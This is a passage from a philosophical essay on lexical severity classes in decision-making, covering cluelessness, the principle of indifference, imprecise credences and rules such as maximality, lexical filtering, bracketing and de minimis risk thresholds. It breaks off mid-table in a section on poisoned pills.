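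One objection is that there is sometimes no number to average. John Maynard Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value. Ramsey (1922) compared him to a surveyor who gives a mountain hidden in mist a "non-numerical height" because he cannot see whether it is taller than the others. But a mountain has a height whether or not anyone can see it, while a credence is a state of the person who holds it, and it is much less obvious that everyone's credences extend to eighteen decimal places. An agent whose beliefs can only be represented by a set of probability functions escapes the averaging argument in this form, but an agent with precise credences escapes it only if the average is exactly zero.

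### When the average is exactly zero

Let d now be the amount by which granola's chance of causing catastrophe exceeds cereal's. The true value of d is almost certainly not zero. But suppose that for every amount x, Brown thinks granola is as likely to be riskier by x as cereal is. The positive and negative values of d then cancel, so its expected value is exactly zero. The collapse argument is right that real effects almost never tie, but the first entries in Brown's utility lists do, so he may choose by crunchiness.

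Philosophers have examined this way out while debating whether anyone can judge acts by their consequences. The worry that no one can goes back at least to G. E. Moore in 1903. James Lenman gave it its best-known recent form in 2000, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) sets out his argument step by step. Many important acts affect which people come to exist, and so do many trivial acts further back in the chain of causes. The foreseeable consequences of such an act are therefore a tiny part of its actual consequences. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly, and we cannot even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Lenman concluded that consequentialism is false, since we plainly can tell that Hitler acted wrongly.

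Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), accepts the part about actual consequences. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child does and the lives of later generations then follow from your stopping.

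Greaves also does not think that all these effects will cancel out. She compares them to a random walk, in which each step is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. The typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after a million steps the walker is, on average, about 800 steps away.

But choosing by expected value depends on your credence in each effect. You can tell many stories in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. Greaves argues that for each one there is an exactly parallel and equally plausible story in which not helping her does. If you give both stories the same credence, together they contribute zero to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it harmless.

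An ordinary consequentialist could accept a slight imbalance between the stories, as long as it was smaller than the good of helping the old lady across the road. Someone who uses severity classes cannot accept any imbalance in the top class, so Brown's argument depends more on the word "precisely" in Greaves's conclusion than Greaves's own argument does.

### The principle of indifference

Giving parallel stories equal credence relies on the principle of indifference, which is that you should have equal credence in mutually exclusive possibilities if you have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman objected that the principle is false, and many philosophers of probability agree.

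The trouble with giving each possibility equal credence is that the result depends on how you divide up the possibilities. Greaves imagines drawing a book from a shelf when you know only that each cover is a single colour. If the possibilities are "red" and "not red", your credence in red should be a half. If they are all the separate colours, it should be much lower. The same problem arises when Brown chooses between granola and cereal. "Granola is riskier" and "cereal is riskier" each get a credence of a half. But if he splits the first into "granola is riskier because of oil" and "granola is riskier because of farming", his credence that granola is riskier rises to two thirds, and he has to choose the cereal.

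Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. If you know nothing about a coin except that someone is about to toss it, any credence in heads other than a half seems arbitrary. Medical statisticians usually start from a "flat" prior, which treats the possibilities evenly before the data come in. A patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for trusting what the doctor says about a test result. Greaves concedes that nobody yet knows how to state the right restriction. *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004) defends a similar position, that practical reasoning needs the principle even though we cannot justify it independently. Hájek doubts that the principle applies even to Greaves's simple cases.

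The parallel stories give Brown a better method than counting possibilities. If he lists oil as a way for granola to be riskier, he must also list it for cereal, and if he divides one side more finely, he must divide the other to match. To check that he has done so, he can swap the words "granola" and "cereal" throughout everything he knows. If nothing of substance changes, he has no basis for leaning either way. This avoids the trick with the three possibilities, but the test is hard to pass, because he fails it if he knows even one fact about one bowl that he doesn't also know about the other.

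### Who owns the granola maker?

Suppose Brown learns that a conglomerate with oil interests owns the granola maker. He knows nothing specific about the cereal maker, but he thinks one food company in ten has such an owner. Suppose also that buying breakfast from a company with such an owner adds 10⁻¹⁸ to the probability of catastrophe, as a chain of three one-in-a-million steps would. Granola then adds 10⁻¹⁸ and cereal adds an expected 10⁻¹⁹. The expected difference of 9 × 10⁻¹⁹ is enough to require him to eat the cereal.

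Symmetrical ignorance, however large, cannot outweigh even the slightest asymmetry in Brown's evidence, such as the one this weak fact creates. There may be unknown effects a billion times larger, in either direction, but if his evidence about them is still symmetrical, they contribute exactly zero to the average, which stays at 9 × 10⁻¹⁹.

The owner does not face simple cluelessness as Greaves defines it. In calculating expected value, she counts even an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable if the choice changes its probability in a definite way. An ordinary consequentialist can include such an effect in the calculation, but it often won't change the choice.

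Brown might reply that good granola sales could persuade the conglomerate to move its money out of oil. He would then have some reason to think granola more dangerous, some reason to think it less dangerous, and no obvious way to weigh the two. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness. Her main example is a charity that gives out bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, which affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this effect makes the world better and that it makes it worse.

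In such cases she thinks no plausible principle of indifference applies. The arguments on each side are not symmetrical, and an inconclusive debate does not oblige anyone to be exactly 50 per cent confident in each conclusion. So the reply does not restore Brown's symmetry. If he has precise credences, he must choose a number by judgement, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if that number made the expected difference exactly zero.

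It is hard to find a realistic choice that escapes this. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) gives a more optimistic, statistical reply to Lenman, arguing that we have good reason to believe certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even if we cannot trace the results of each act. This helps a consequentialist, but for someone who sorts outcomes into severity classes, every such pattern that affects outcomes in the top class is another asymmetry.

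The features that make one option more pleasant can make the risks unequal. If granola is crunchier, it may take longer to eat, so Brown leaves home a little later and perhaps drives in heavier traffic. Strawberry and vanilla yoghurt from the same factory are closer to symmetrical, but the vanilla has probably travelled further than the strawberries. Two boxes of the same granola, side by side on a shelf, might be truly symmetrical, but they are equally crunchy, so neither is more pleasant to eat.

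## When the evidence does not settle which option is safer

If Brown has precise credences, he has to put an exact figure on how the two arguments about the granola maker's owner balance. Many philosophers think his evidence doesn't support any one figure over all the others. They would represent his beliefs with a set of probability functions, which makes his credence imprecise. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for doing so in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. Any single figure would be arbitrary and would misdescribe how unsure he is. A set can also follow the evidence more closely, because it can contain every function compatible with what he knows.

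Each function in the set is precise. *Imprecise Probabilities* mentions a picture of the set as a group of avatars, and we can think of each avatar as having an exact opinion about everything. For any proposition, the group then has a lowest and a highest credence. Brown's credence in rain tomorrow might run from 0.3 to 0.5, and no single number in that range is his real credence.

### A column for each probability function

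With a set of functions, an option has one list of expected utilities per function. Placed side by side, the lists form a table with a row for each class and a column for each function.

In one trade-off case, B brings one more unit of enjoyment than A, and A's advantage in avoiding catastrophe ranges from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁹ across the functions in the agent's set. Subtracting B's table from A's gives the following, with three functions representing the whole set.

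| A's advantage over B | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |
| Everyday enjoyment | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of a million, but A has the advantage on all of them. A's list ranks above B's whichever function we use, so an agent with severity classes must choose A. Imprecise credence makes no difference here, because the agent is unsure only of the size of the advantage.

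Our result depends on subtracting before looking at the range. Suppose the background risk of catastrophe could be anything from one in a thousand to one in twenty. The expected scores of A and B then both run from about −0.05 to −0.001. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) describes a rule called interval dominance, which ranks one option above another only if the whole range of the first lies above that of the second. That rule ranks neither A nor B above the other, even though A is safer on every function. If we compare the options one function at a time, the background risk cancels out, as it did for the two bowls.

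Now suppose the functions put A's advantage anywhere between −10⁻¹² and 2 × 10⁻¹².

| A's advantage over B | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | −10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| Everyday enjoyment | −1 | −1 |

B is safer on the first function and A is safer on the second, so the comparison is indeterminate, not tied. If A and B were tied, making A safer by 10⁻¹³ on every function would make it the better option. Here, the same change leaves A's advantage ranging from −9 × 10⁻¹³ to 2.1 × 10⁻¹², so the comparison is still indeterminate.

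If the agent gave the two functions equal weight, A's average advantage would be 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the top class would settle the choice in A's favour. But a weighted average of probability functions is itself a probability function, so the agent would then have a precise credence. Kollin and colleagues think it borders on incoherence to demand exact weights from someone who has admitted that exact probabilities would be arbitrary.

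### Rules for choosing with a set

The most common rule is maximality, which permits an option unless another available option is determinately better. One option is determinately better than another if it is at least as good on every function in the set and better on at least one. In the second case, neither A nor B is determinately better than the other, so maximality permits both.

A stricter rule, E-admissibility, permits an option only if it is best on at least one function in the set. With two options, the rule gives the same answer, because B is best on the first function and A on the second. The rules can differ when there is a third option. The table gives top-class scores relative to B, in units of 10⁻¹², for a compromise option C and for choosing between A and B by rolling a die.

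| Option | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Roll a die: A on a one or two, otherwise B | −0.33 | 0.67 |

If the die is unavailable, maximality permits C, because neither A nor B beats it on both functions. E-admissibility forbids C, because it is not best on either function. The die gives some support to E-admissibility. Rolling it beats C on both functions, and under standard assumptions, whenever an option is best on none of the functions, some lottery beats it on all of them. Elliott Thornley used this fact in *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions and mixed actions*, which won a 2026 competition on cluelessness run by the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. In the judges' comments, published in *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), Jesse Clifton called the argument neat but doubted that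 being best on one function is a strong reason to choose an option, because it may be terrible on another.

Both rules let the agent choose either A or B, and neither requires the agent to consider enjoyment. An agent that wants a definite answer from the top class might use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst expected value is highest. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* compares this to a game against an opponent who picks the probability function that is worst for the agent.

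To apply maximin we need each option's own expected score, so suppose the background risk of catastrophe is 0.01 on both functions.

| Probability of catastrophe | Function 1 | Function 2 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 + 10⁻¹² | 0.01 | 0.01 + 10⁻¹² |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 + 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.01 + 2 × 10⁻¹² |

Maximin ranks A above B because A's worst expected value is better by one in a trillion, and the unit of enjoyment does not affect the ranking. A tiny difference in worst expected value now decides the choice, instead of a tiny difference in expected value. Exact ties are no easier to find between worst cases than between averages.

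Maximin can also make the choice depend on background risk that the agent cannot affect. If the background risk in the example were instead 0.05 on the first function and 0.01 on the second, the first function would be the worst for both options. B is safer on that function by 10⁻¹², so B would win. Each option would add the same risk as before, and only the background risk on one function would have changed.

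### Two ways to reach the next class

In the second case, the agent can't tell which option is safer but knows that B is more enjoyable. In *Lexical Filtering*, another essay for the competition, Kuutti Lappalainen considers whether that should settle the choice. The EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) dates the essay 17 August 2026, and the judges put it first on their shortlist after the three prizewinners.

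Lappalainen considers two rules. Under the first, which I will call the tie-only rule, we compare the options in the next class only if they are exactly equal in the higher class on every function. Brown's bowls might meet that condition if his evidence about them were perfectly symmetrical. A row containing both plus and minus signs does not meet it, so under the tie-only rule we stop at the top class and may choose either option.

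The second rule is lexical filtering. The agent starts with the whole menu, removes every option that is determinately worse than another in the top class, and passes the survivors to the next class. There it does the same again, and so on down. If E_P(uᵢ(a)) is the expected utility of option a in class i according to function P, then a is determinately worse than b in class i when

E_P(uᵢ(a)) ≤ E_P(uᵢ(b)) for every P in the set, and

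E_P(uᵢ(a)) < E_P(uᵢ(b)) for at least one P.

In the first case, B is determinately worse than A in the top class, so filtering removes B and requires A, as the tie-only rule does. In the second case, filtering removes neither option in the top class. A is determinately worse than B in enjoyment, so filtering then requires B.

Filtering would let Brown choose the crunchier bowl without claiming that the bowls are equally safe. It is also a reply to the collapse argument. Lappalainen has remarked in the forum's discussions that the strongest argument against severity classes is that ties almost never occur, and that this argument loses its force when credences are imprecise, because indeterminate comparisons are then common.

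The main argument for filtering is that the agent cares about enjoyment and the top class gives it no reason to prefer A, so taking A would mean giving up a unit of enjoyment for no benefit that the agent can identify. Filtering also never selects an option that is determinately worse in the top class than another on the menu, because it removes all such options first.

A defender of the tie-only rule can reply that the top class still bears on the choice, because on one of the functions A is safer by an amount that no quantity of enjoyment could make up for. The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a similar point about comparing the interests of different people. He argues that if two options are not comparable for one person, a small advantage to somebody else need not settle the choice, "For there was no tie to be broken". Kollin and colleagues, who quote him, reply that this begs the question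 because it assumes that indeterminate reasons still have weight. I think their reply is fair, but it leaves us with two views about what an indeterminate comparison means for choice and no neutral way to decide between them, so we have to look at what each rule does.

### One extra function

In the first case, A is safer by between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and both the tie-only rule and filtering require A. If we add a single function on which B is safer by 10⁻²⁰, the comparison becomes indeterminate. The tie-only rule then permits either option, and filtering requires B.

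Magnus Vinding, who shared second place in the competition, objected to maximality partly because it is so sensitive to outliers like this one. The problem is worse for filtering, where the outlier turns one firm requirement into the opposite one. Brown's breakfast again depends on whether one slightly eccentric probability function belongs in his set, which nobody could verify. Clifton described the boundaries of such sets as "hopelessly fuzzy".

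Lappalainen accepts the sudden switch. On this view, a function belongs in the set because the agent can find no more plausible function, and the set contains no information about how much each function should count. If one admissible function disagrees with the rest, the agent's evidence doesn't settle which option is better, and a rule that ignored the disagreement would misrepresent the situation.

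Vinding suggested that preferences should come in degrees instead. In one of his formulas, the degree is the difference between the midpoints of the two options' ranges, divided by the sum of their half-widths. In the maximin example with equal background risks, the midpoints differ by 5 × 10⁻¹³ and the half-widths add up to 1.5 × 10⁻¹², so A is preferable to degree one third. This handles outliers more smoothly, but the lower classes still don't affect the choice unless the midpoints in the top class coincide exactly, because otherwise the agent prefers one option to some degree in that class.

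### What filtering costs

Lappalainen gives three examples in which filtering breaks a familiar principle of rational choice. The first uses two probability functions, and the second class has the same values on both. Higher numbers are better.

| Option | Top class, function 1 | Top class, function 2 | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | −1 |

C beats B on both functions, which eliminates B. A remains because it is best on the first function, and it then beats C in the second class by 0 to −1. If C is unavailable, nothing eliminates B, so A and B both reach the second class, where B wins by 5 to 0. The agent therefore chooses A when C is available and B when it isn't, even though it never chooses C.

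This violates Sen's alpha, the principle that an option permissible on a larger menu remains permissible when we remove some of the others. Herlitz (2019), in *Nondeterminacy, Two-Step Models, and Justified Choice*, shows that any approach that uses a secondary criterion when the primary one fails to determine a best option may violate the same principle, which he calls Basic Contraction Consistency. He suggests that people who favour such approaches should restrict what can serve as a secondary criterion.

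Lappalainen argues in defence that C matters even though the agent doesn't choose it, because C is the reason for rejecting B. That explains the change, but I don't find it very reassuring. The agent rejects B because C is safer, but then chooses A, which is not determinately safer than B and is five units worse in the second class.

The second example is a cycle.

| Option | Top class, function 1 | Top class, function 2 | Second class |
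|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C beats A in the top class. A and B are indeterminate there, and A wins in the second class. B and C are also indeterminate in the top class, and B wins in the second. So the agent chooses C over A, A over B and B over C. This happens because indeterminacy isn't transitive. A is not comparable with B, and B is not comparable with C, but A and C are comparable. (Rules that treat small differences as ties can go round in circles for a similar reason.)

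Someone who can predict these choices can exploit them. Suppose the agent holds A and can make three swaps in turn, each of which loses 0.1 units of top-class value.

| Holding | Top class, function 1 | Top class, function 2 | Second class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the start | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| C, after one payment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, after two payments | 1.8 | −1.2 | 5 |
| A, after three payments | −0.3 | −0.3 | 10 |

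Filtering recommends each swap when the agent considers that swap on its own. The agent accepts the first because C is better in the top class, and the other two because the top class is indeterminate and they are improvements in the second class. It ends up with the option it started with, but 0.3 units worse off in the top class on both functions. This is awkward for someone who uses severity classes, because they would refuse to give up even a billionth of a unit in the top class for any amount of enjoyment.

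The third example concerns information. Suppose A is building a flood barrier and B is leaving the coast as it is, which saves some money. The next great storm is equally likely to come from the north or the south. The barrier will be very useful against storms from one direction and slightly harmful in storms from the other, but the agent can't say which is which. (The story is mine, but the numbers are Lappalainen's.)

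| A's advantage over B | Function 1 | Function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top class, direction unknown | 4 | 4 |
| Top class, storm from the north | 10 | −2 |
| Top class, storm from the south | −2 | 10 |
| Second class, in every case | −1 | −1 |

While the storm's direction is unknown, the barrier has an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 2 on each function. Its expected advantage is therefore 4 on both, and the agent should build it. Suppose someone then offers to tell the agent where the storm will come from. Whether the answer is north or south, the barrier's advantage will be 10 on one function and −2 on the other, so it will be indeterminate which option is better, and the agent will choose B, saving the money.

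This violates the sure-thing principle, which says that if you would prefer an option on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, you should prefer it without knowing. Without the information, the agent will build the barrier, which is worth 4 in the top class on both functions. Because it can foresee what it would do if it had the information, it would give up anything worth less than 4 to stay ignorant. The underlying effect, in which learning something makes a credence less precise, is called dilation and is common with imprecise credences.

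The tie-only rule avoids all three results, but mainly because it rules out so little. After the agent hears the weather report, the rule permits either choosing the barrier or saving the money. It also permits going round the cycle, but never requires it. Kollin and colleagues discuss a case in which an agent can swap A for an option B that is not comparable with it, and then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. If B is not comparable with the worse version either, maximality permits both swaps, and an agent who makes them ends up with a worse version of what it started with. So an agent following the tie-only rule still needs some way of handling sequences of choices.

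### Choosing whole plans

Lappalainen's answer to the money pump and the payment for ignorance is to choose between plans, an idea from Wlodek Rabinowicz, who calls it wise choice. A plan is permissible if it is feasible and no other feasible plan has a determinately better result. A plan is feasible if, at every point along the way, no other feasible plan that also reaches that point has determinately better prospects.

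In the money pump, the agent can see at the start that making all three swaps would leave it with A and a loss of 0.3, while refusing them all would leave it with A and no loss. The plan of making all three therefore fails the first test. The agent can still make one or two of the swaps, but it won't make all three.

In the flood barrier case, the agent can plan to listen to the report and build the barrier anyway. That plan has an expected advantage of 4, costs nothing and never requires the agent to do something determinately worse in the top class. But the agent has to keep to the plan after learning that the storm is coming from the north, when the top class is indeterminate and the second class favours saving the money. Lappalainen describes keeping to the plan as a weak form of resoluteness, because the commitment comes from more important values constraining less important ones.

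This seems reasonable to ask of an agent that can foresee its choices, but it is harder for people. Someone who doesn't know that a third swap is coming can't compare the plan that includes it with making no swaps, and Lappalainen concedes that an agent with limited foresight may fall into the pump before recognising it. An agent that follows a rule without cycles doesn't need this foresight. Planning also doesn't help with the first example, where the agent's preference between A and B depends on whether C is available, because that example involves no sequence of choices.

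### Falling back on beauty

A commenter on Lappalainen's essay raised a different worry. Suppose a utilitarian gives about ten per cent credence to the view that the effects of our actions wash out after roughly a hundred years. If that view is right, she can tell which actions are better, because near-term effects are easier to judge, but otherwise she has no idea. Filtering doesn't let her act on the view, because it is a claim about the world and filtering moves only from one value to another. If the next value on her list is beauty, she has to do whatever makes the world more beautiful. The commenter found this strange because utilitarianism combined with the view that effects wash out seemed infinitely more plausible than the idea that beauty matters, and would also tell her what to do.

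Lappalainen replied that her ten per cent is already in the calculation. Let one action do one unit more good than another in the near term, and let its further effects, if they don't wash out, be anywhere from 1,000 units worse to 1,000 units better. Giving ten per cent credence to their washing out multiplies the uncertain part by 0.9:

1 + 0.9 × (−1,000) = −899

1 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 901

The comparison is still indeterminate. To act on the near-term view alone, she would have to consult it separately once her main view had failed, which conflicts with having given it a definite share of her credence. Lappalainen argued that values are different because severity classes already rank them. Beauty came last on Lappalainen's own list, below welfare, moral rules and virtue.

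The arithmetic is right, and it shows that the commenter's utilitarian can't get what she wants by adjusting her credences. But I think the objection still holds in another form. The near-term effects concern welfare, which she cares about more than beauty, and she knows which option they favor. It is odd to set aside a known gain in a more important value and let a less important one decide, merely because the known gain belongs to the same class as something unknown.

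### Setting aside what we are clueless about

Kollin and colleagues propose a way to use that known gain. Their main example, taken from Andreas Mogensen, is a choice between donating to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. They consider three beneficiaries. A child saved by the nets gains 10, a child granted a wish gains 1, and future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability of resources running out is 0.3 after a donation to Make-A-Wish, but anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8 after a donation to the malaria charity, because saving lives may increase the population.

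The donation to Make-A-Wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. The malaria charity's expected value is 15 if the probability of the −100 outcome is 0.3, and −60 if it is 0.8. The comparison is indeterminate only because of the effects on future generations. Without them, the malaria charity is better, with a value of 10 against 1. Kollin and colleagues call leaving out such effects bracketing.

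They give two versions of bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing compares the options for each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is indeterminate, and adds up the values for the rest. This is simple, but it can go badly wrong. In the next example, the probability of an event E could be anything from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the values for three people, followed by the total.

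| Option | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| b | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Option b is better by nine units in total whether or not E happens. But it is better for the second person only if E does not happen, and for the third only if E does. Both comparisons are indeterminate, so bottom-up bracketing ignores both people and chooses a, which is better for the first person by one unit.

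Top-down bracketing avoids this by using the largest groups of beneficiaries for whom the comparison is determinate. Here all three people form such a group, so it favors b. In the donation case the largest such group contains the two children, so it favors the malaria charity. If several such groups cannot be enlarged and the comparison favors different options for different groups, this version gives no verdict.

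Both versions can also cycle, because which people count changes from one pair of options to the next. Filtering has much the same fault, since the class that decides changes from pair to pair. Kollin and colleagues also rely on wise choice to avoid money pumps, and they suspect that their version for sequences of choices may handle information gathering badly.

Bracketing is hard to apply because someone has to decide what counts as a beneficiary. If our choices affect who is born, it may be unclear which future person under one option corresponds to which under the other. Kollin and colleagues suggest using regions of space and time instead of people. Even with a good answer, bracketing might not give much guidance. Anthony DiGiovanni, one of the paper's four authors and a judge of the competition, commented in 2026 that donating to the malaria charity seems good for some far-future people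 and bad for others, and that we can't say how the good and bad balance. Aldred and Tremlett record that he was pessimistic that even the best-motivated versions of bracketing would guide action.

The two proposals give different verdicts on the drive to the pharmacy. Suppose the drive adds one in a hundred million to the chance that someone dies on the road today, and could raise or lower the expected number of deaths in later generations by up to 0.001. Deaths now and deaths later both belong to the top class, so it is indeterminate which option does better in that class. Under filtering, the choice then depends on headaches, so you should fetch the painkillers, which is the verdict most people want.

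Now suppose your brakes are faulty and the risk of killing someone today is one in ten thousand. The total ranges from 0.0009 fewer expected deaths to 0.0011 more, which is still indeterminate, so under filtering you would still drive out for the painkillers. Lappalainen might reply that other values can rule this out. In the forum's discussions, Lappalainen said that you don't need to know what is best for the world overall to know that you shouldn't kick puppies. A rule against endangering people would rule out this drive if it ranked above relieving headaches. But it would also have to allow the drive with good brakes, so it could not treat every risk to a life, however small, as a violation.

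Top-down bracketing within the top class sets aside later generations but still counts the people on the road today. It therefore forbids the drive with faulty brakes. It also forbids the drive with good brakes, because a risk of one in a hundred million is still a determinate difference in the top class, so your friend's headache is never considered.

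## Ignoring outcomes that are very improbable

If a risk of one in a hundred million can keep you from fetching a friend's painkillers, an obvious response is to ignore risks that small. Most of us already do. Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, describes a cook deciding whether to drive to the shops for a missing ingredient. The cook considers the time and effort, and perhaps whether the shops are open, but not the chance of killing someone on the way. An agent with severity classes who wants to do the same has to say when a risk is small enough to ignore.

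### All risks, none or some

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every answer goes wrong. He considers an option that will certainly produce a large amount of some lesser good but has a probability p of violating a higher priority. The alternative does neither. There are three policies an agent might follow:

- Zero risk tolerance: refuse the option whenever p is above 0, however much of the lesser good it brings.
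- Maximal risk tolerance: accept the option whenever p is below 1, provided it brings enough of the lesser good.
- A risk threshold: refuse the option if p is above some value t between 0 and 1, and accept it if p is below t and it brings enough of the lesser good.

Lexicographic expected utility is a form of zero tolerance. Huemer illustrates the consequences of zero tolerance with Derek Parfit's Perfectionism, the view that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. In his example, a donor who holds this view has to choose between an art school and a charity for people whose lives are barely worth living. Nearly anyone who is trained and paid to try has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so under zero tolerance the donor must give everything to art, and so must every other donor. Under maximal tolerance, the priority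 of masterpieces would never affect what anyone does, because no donation is ever certain to produce one.

That leaves the threshold. Suppose it is 10 per cent, and you have $20,000 to give away. Two struggling artists each need $10,000 to carry on working, and each would have a 9 per cent chance of producing a masterpiece with your help. (Huemer says only that each chance is slightly below the threshold.) A gift to the first artist is a mistake, because 9 per cent is too low and the money would do a lot of good for the poor. A gift to the second is a mistake for the same reason. But if you support both, the chance of at least one masterpiece is

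1 − 0.91 × 0.91 = 0.1719,

or about 17 per cent. That is above the threshold, so you should support both. Each gift is wrong and the pair is right, which violates a principle Huemer calls Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right. With harms the problem runs the other way. Two acts that each carry a 9 per cent risk of catastrophe may both be permissible, while doing both is forbidden.

Sometimes it makes sense to judge a pair of acts differently from each act on its own. If cutting either the red or the blue wire defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off, you should cut only one. But in that case cutting one wire changes what happens when you cut the other, whereas the artists don't affect each other.

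Huemer credits the argument against thresholds to earlier writers, including Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (not the Martin Smith of the pharmacy drive), who published it in 2006. Their example was a skier who endangers several other people, perhaps unintentionally. According to Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Shelly Kagan had already asked in 1991 whether moral constraints forbid all risks, none or some. Huemer extended the argument from absolute prohibitions to any theory on which some considerations outweigh any amount of others, including theories that use severity classes.

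### Ways to save the threshold

The obvious repair is to apply the threshold to series of acts as well as to single acts. A second risky act is then wrong if you have already performed the first. Huemer objects that this rule would forbid nearly any criminal justice system in a large society. Suppose there is an absolute prohibition on punishing the innocent, with a threshold of t. Even if courts convict only when the probability of innocence is below a thousandth of t, they will almost certainly punish some innocent person over millions of trials, so the repaired rule forbids the whole policy.

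The repair also raises the question of whose acts belong to the series. If the series includes everyone's acts, the standard of proof has to rise each time a jury anywhere convicts someone. If it includes only your own, a jury that has already convicted a defendant with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need to be 99 per cent sure of the next one's guilt, while a new jury would need to be only 95 per cent sure. Members of the same jury could also need different standards if only some of them had convicted someone before.

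Another fix limits the risk to each individual. Courts can then continue, because each innocent person has only a small chance of being convicted. Huemer replies with the example of a soldier in a just war who can end it in any of three ways, each of which would save many more people than it killed. In this example, the limit is 10 per cent.

| Tactic | Result | Greatest risk to any one innocent person |
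|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother | 10.1% chance of killing one innocent person | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building | 10% chance of killing 500 innocent people | 10% |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random | Certain to kill a million innocent people | 10% |

The limit rules out only the first tactic, which is plainly the least bad. A limit on individual risk wouldn't help Brown choose his breakfast anyway, because the destruction of the universe would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it equals the total risk.

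Huemer also considers the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes intended harms from foreseen side effects. If the absolute prohibition covers only intended harms, perhaps we can be certain we are not violating it, since we know our own intentions. But we may have unconscious intentions, and we may intend to harm someone without being sure whether that person is innocent, in which case the same three policies arise again. This reply would hardly work for severity classes, because they rank outcomes, and a catastrophe is just as grave if nobody intended it.

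Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priorities, which the threshold was supposed to protect. If a violation that is certain to happen gives you a reason of finite weight W, then a probability p of violation gives you a reason of weight p × W. This makes his theory Archimedean.

### How to leave an outcome out

Lee-Stronach keeps the priorities and adopts a threshold, and Smith develops the idea further. The usual name is a de minimis threshold, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. In Smith's version the agent proceeds as follows:

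1. List the possible outcomes of each option, with their probabilities.
2. Drop every outcome whose probability is below t.
3. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
4. Calculate the expected utility in each class and compare the resulting lists lexicographically.

Suppose an option has three possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.0099 and 0.0001, and the threshold is 0.001. The agent drops the last outcome and rescales the others to about 0.9901 and 0.0099. Now suppose the agent learns that the most likely outcome will not happen. Based on the original figures, the remaining two outcomes now have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, so the ignored outcome is well above the threshold. An agent that had kept only the rescaled figures could not have worked this out. Lee-Stronach leaves improbable outcomes out of the description of the decision.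 Partly because of this problem, Smith prefers to keep them in the description and drop them only in the calculation.

With a threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷, or one in five million, the drive to the pharmacy scores (0, 0) and staying at home scores (0, −1), so you may go. A certain death still outweighs any number of headaches. Smith argues that a headache matters only once we have taken appropriate precautions against the loss of life, and that those precautions need not reduce the risk to zero. On this view, even an ideal reasoner with unlimited time has reason to ignore small risks. If you treat every drive as a matter of life and death, the headache never affects your choice.

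Any particular probability threshold for ignoring outcomes looks arbitrary. Some writers on risk management have proposed one figure for every context, and others would base it on the background risks that people accept in daily life. But background risks vary with time and place, and people do not always ignore them. Lee-Stronach and Smith let the threshold vary with what is at stake. Smith also treats it as another input to the decision, which we can set by asking which choices seem reasonable. This makes the theory more flexible, but it gives little guidance to someone who doesn't already know which risks to ignore.

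### Ten poisoned pills

A more serious difficulty comes from step 1. You have a pile of ten million pills that look exactly alike. One contains poison and the rest are painkillers. If you give your friend a pill at random, the probability of poisoning is 10⁻⁷. That is below the threshold of 2 × 10⁻⁷, so you may ignore it and hand over a pill. (Smith prints the decimals ten times too small for a pile of this size. These are the corrected figures.)

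If the pile contains ten poisoned pills, the probability of poisoning rises to 10⁻⁶, which is above the threshold, so it seems that you may no longer hand one over. But we can count death from each poisoned pill as a separate outcome with a probability of 10⁻⁷, which is below the threshold.

| How we divide the outcomes | Probability of each poisoning outcome | Utility list for handing over a pill | Verdict |
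|---|---|---|---|
| Poison or painkiller | 10⁻⁶ | (−10⁻⁶, 0) | Forbidden |
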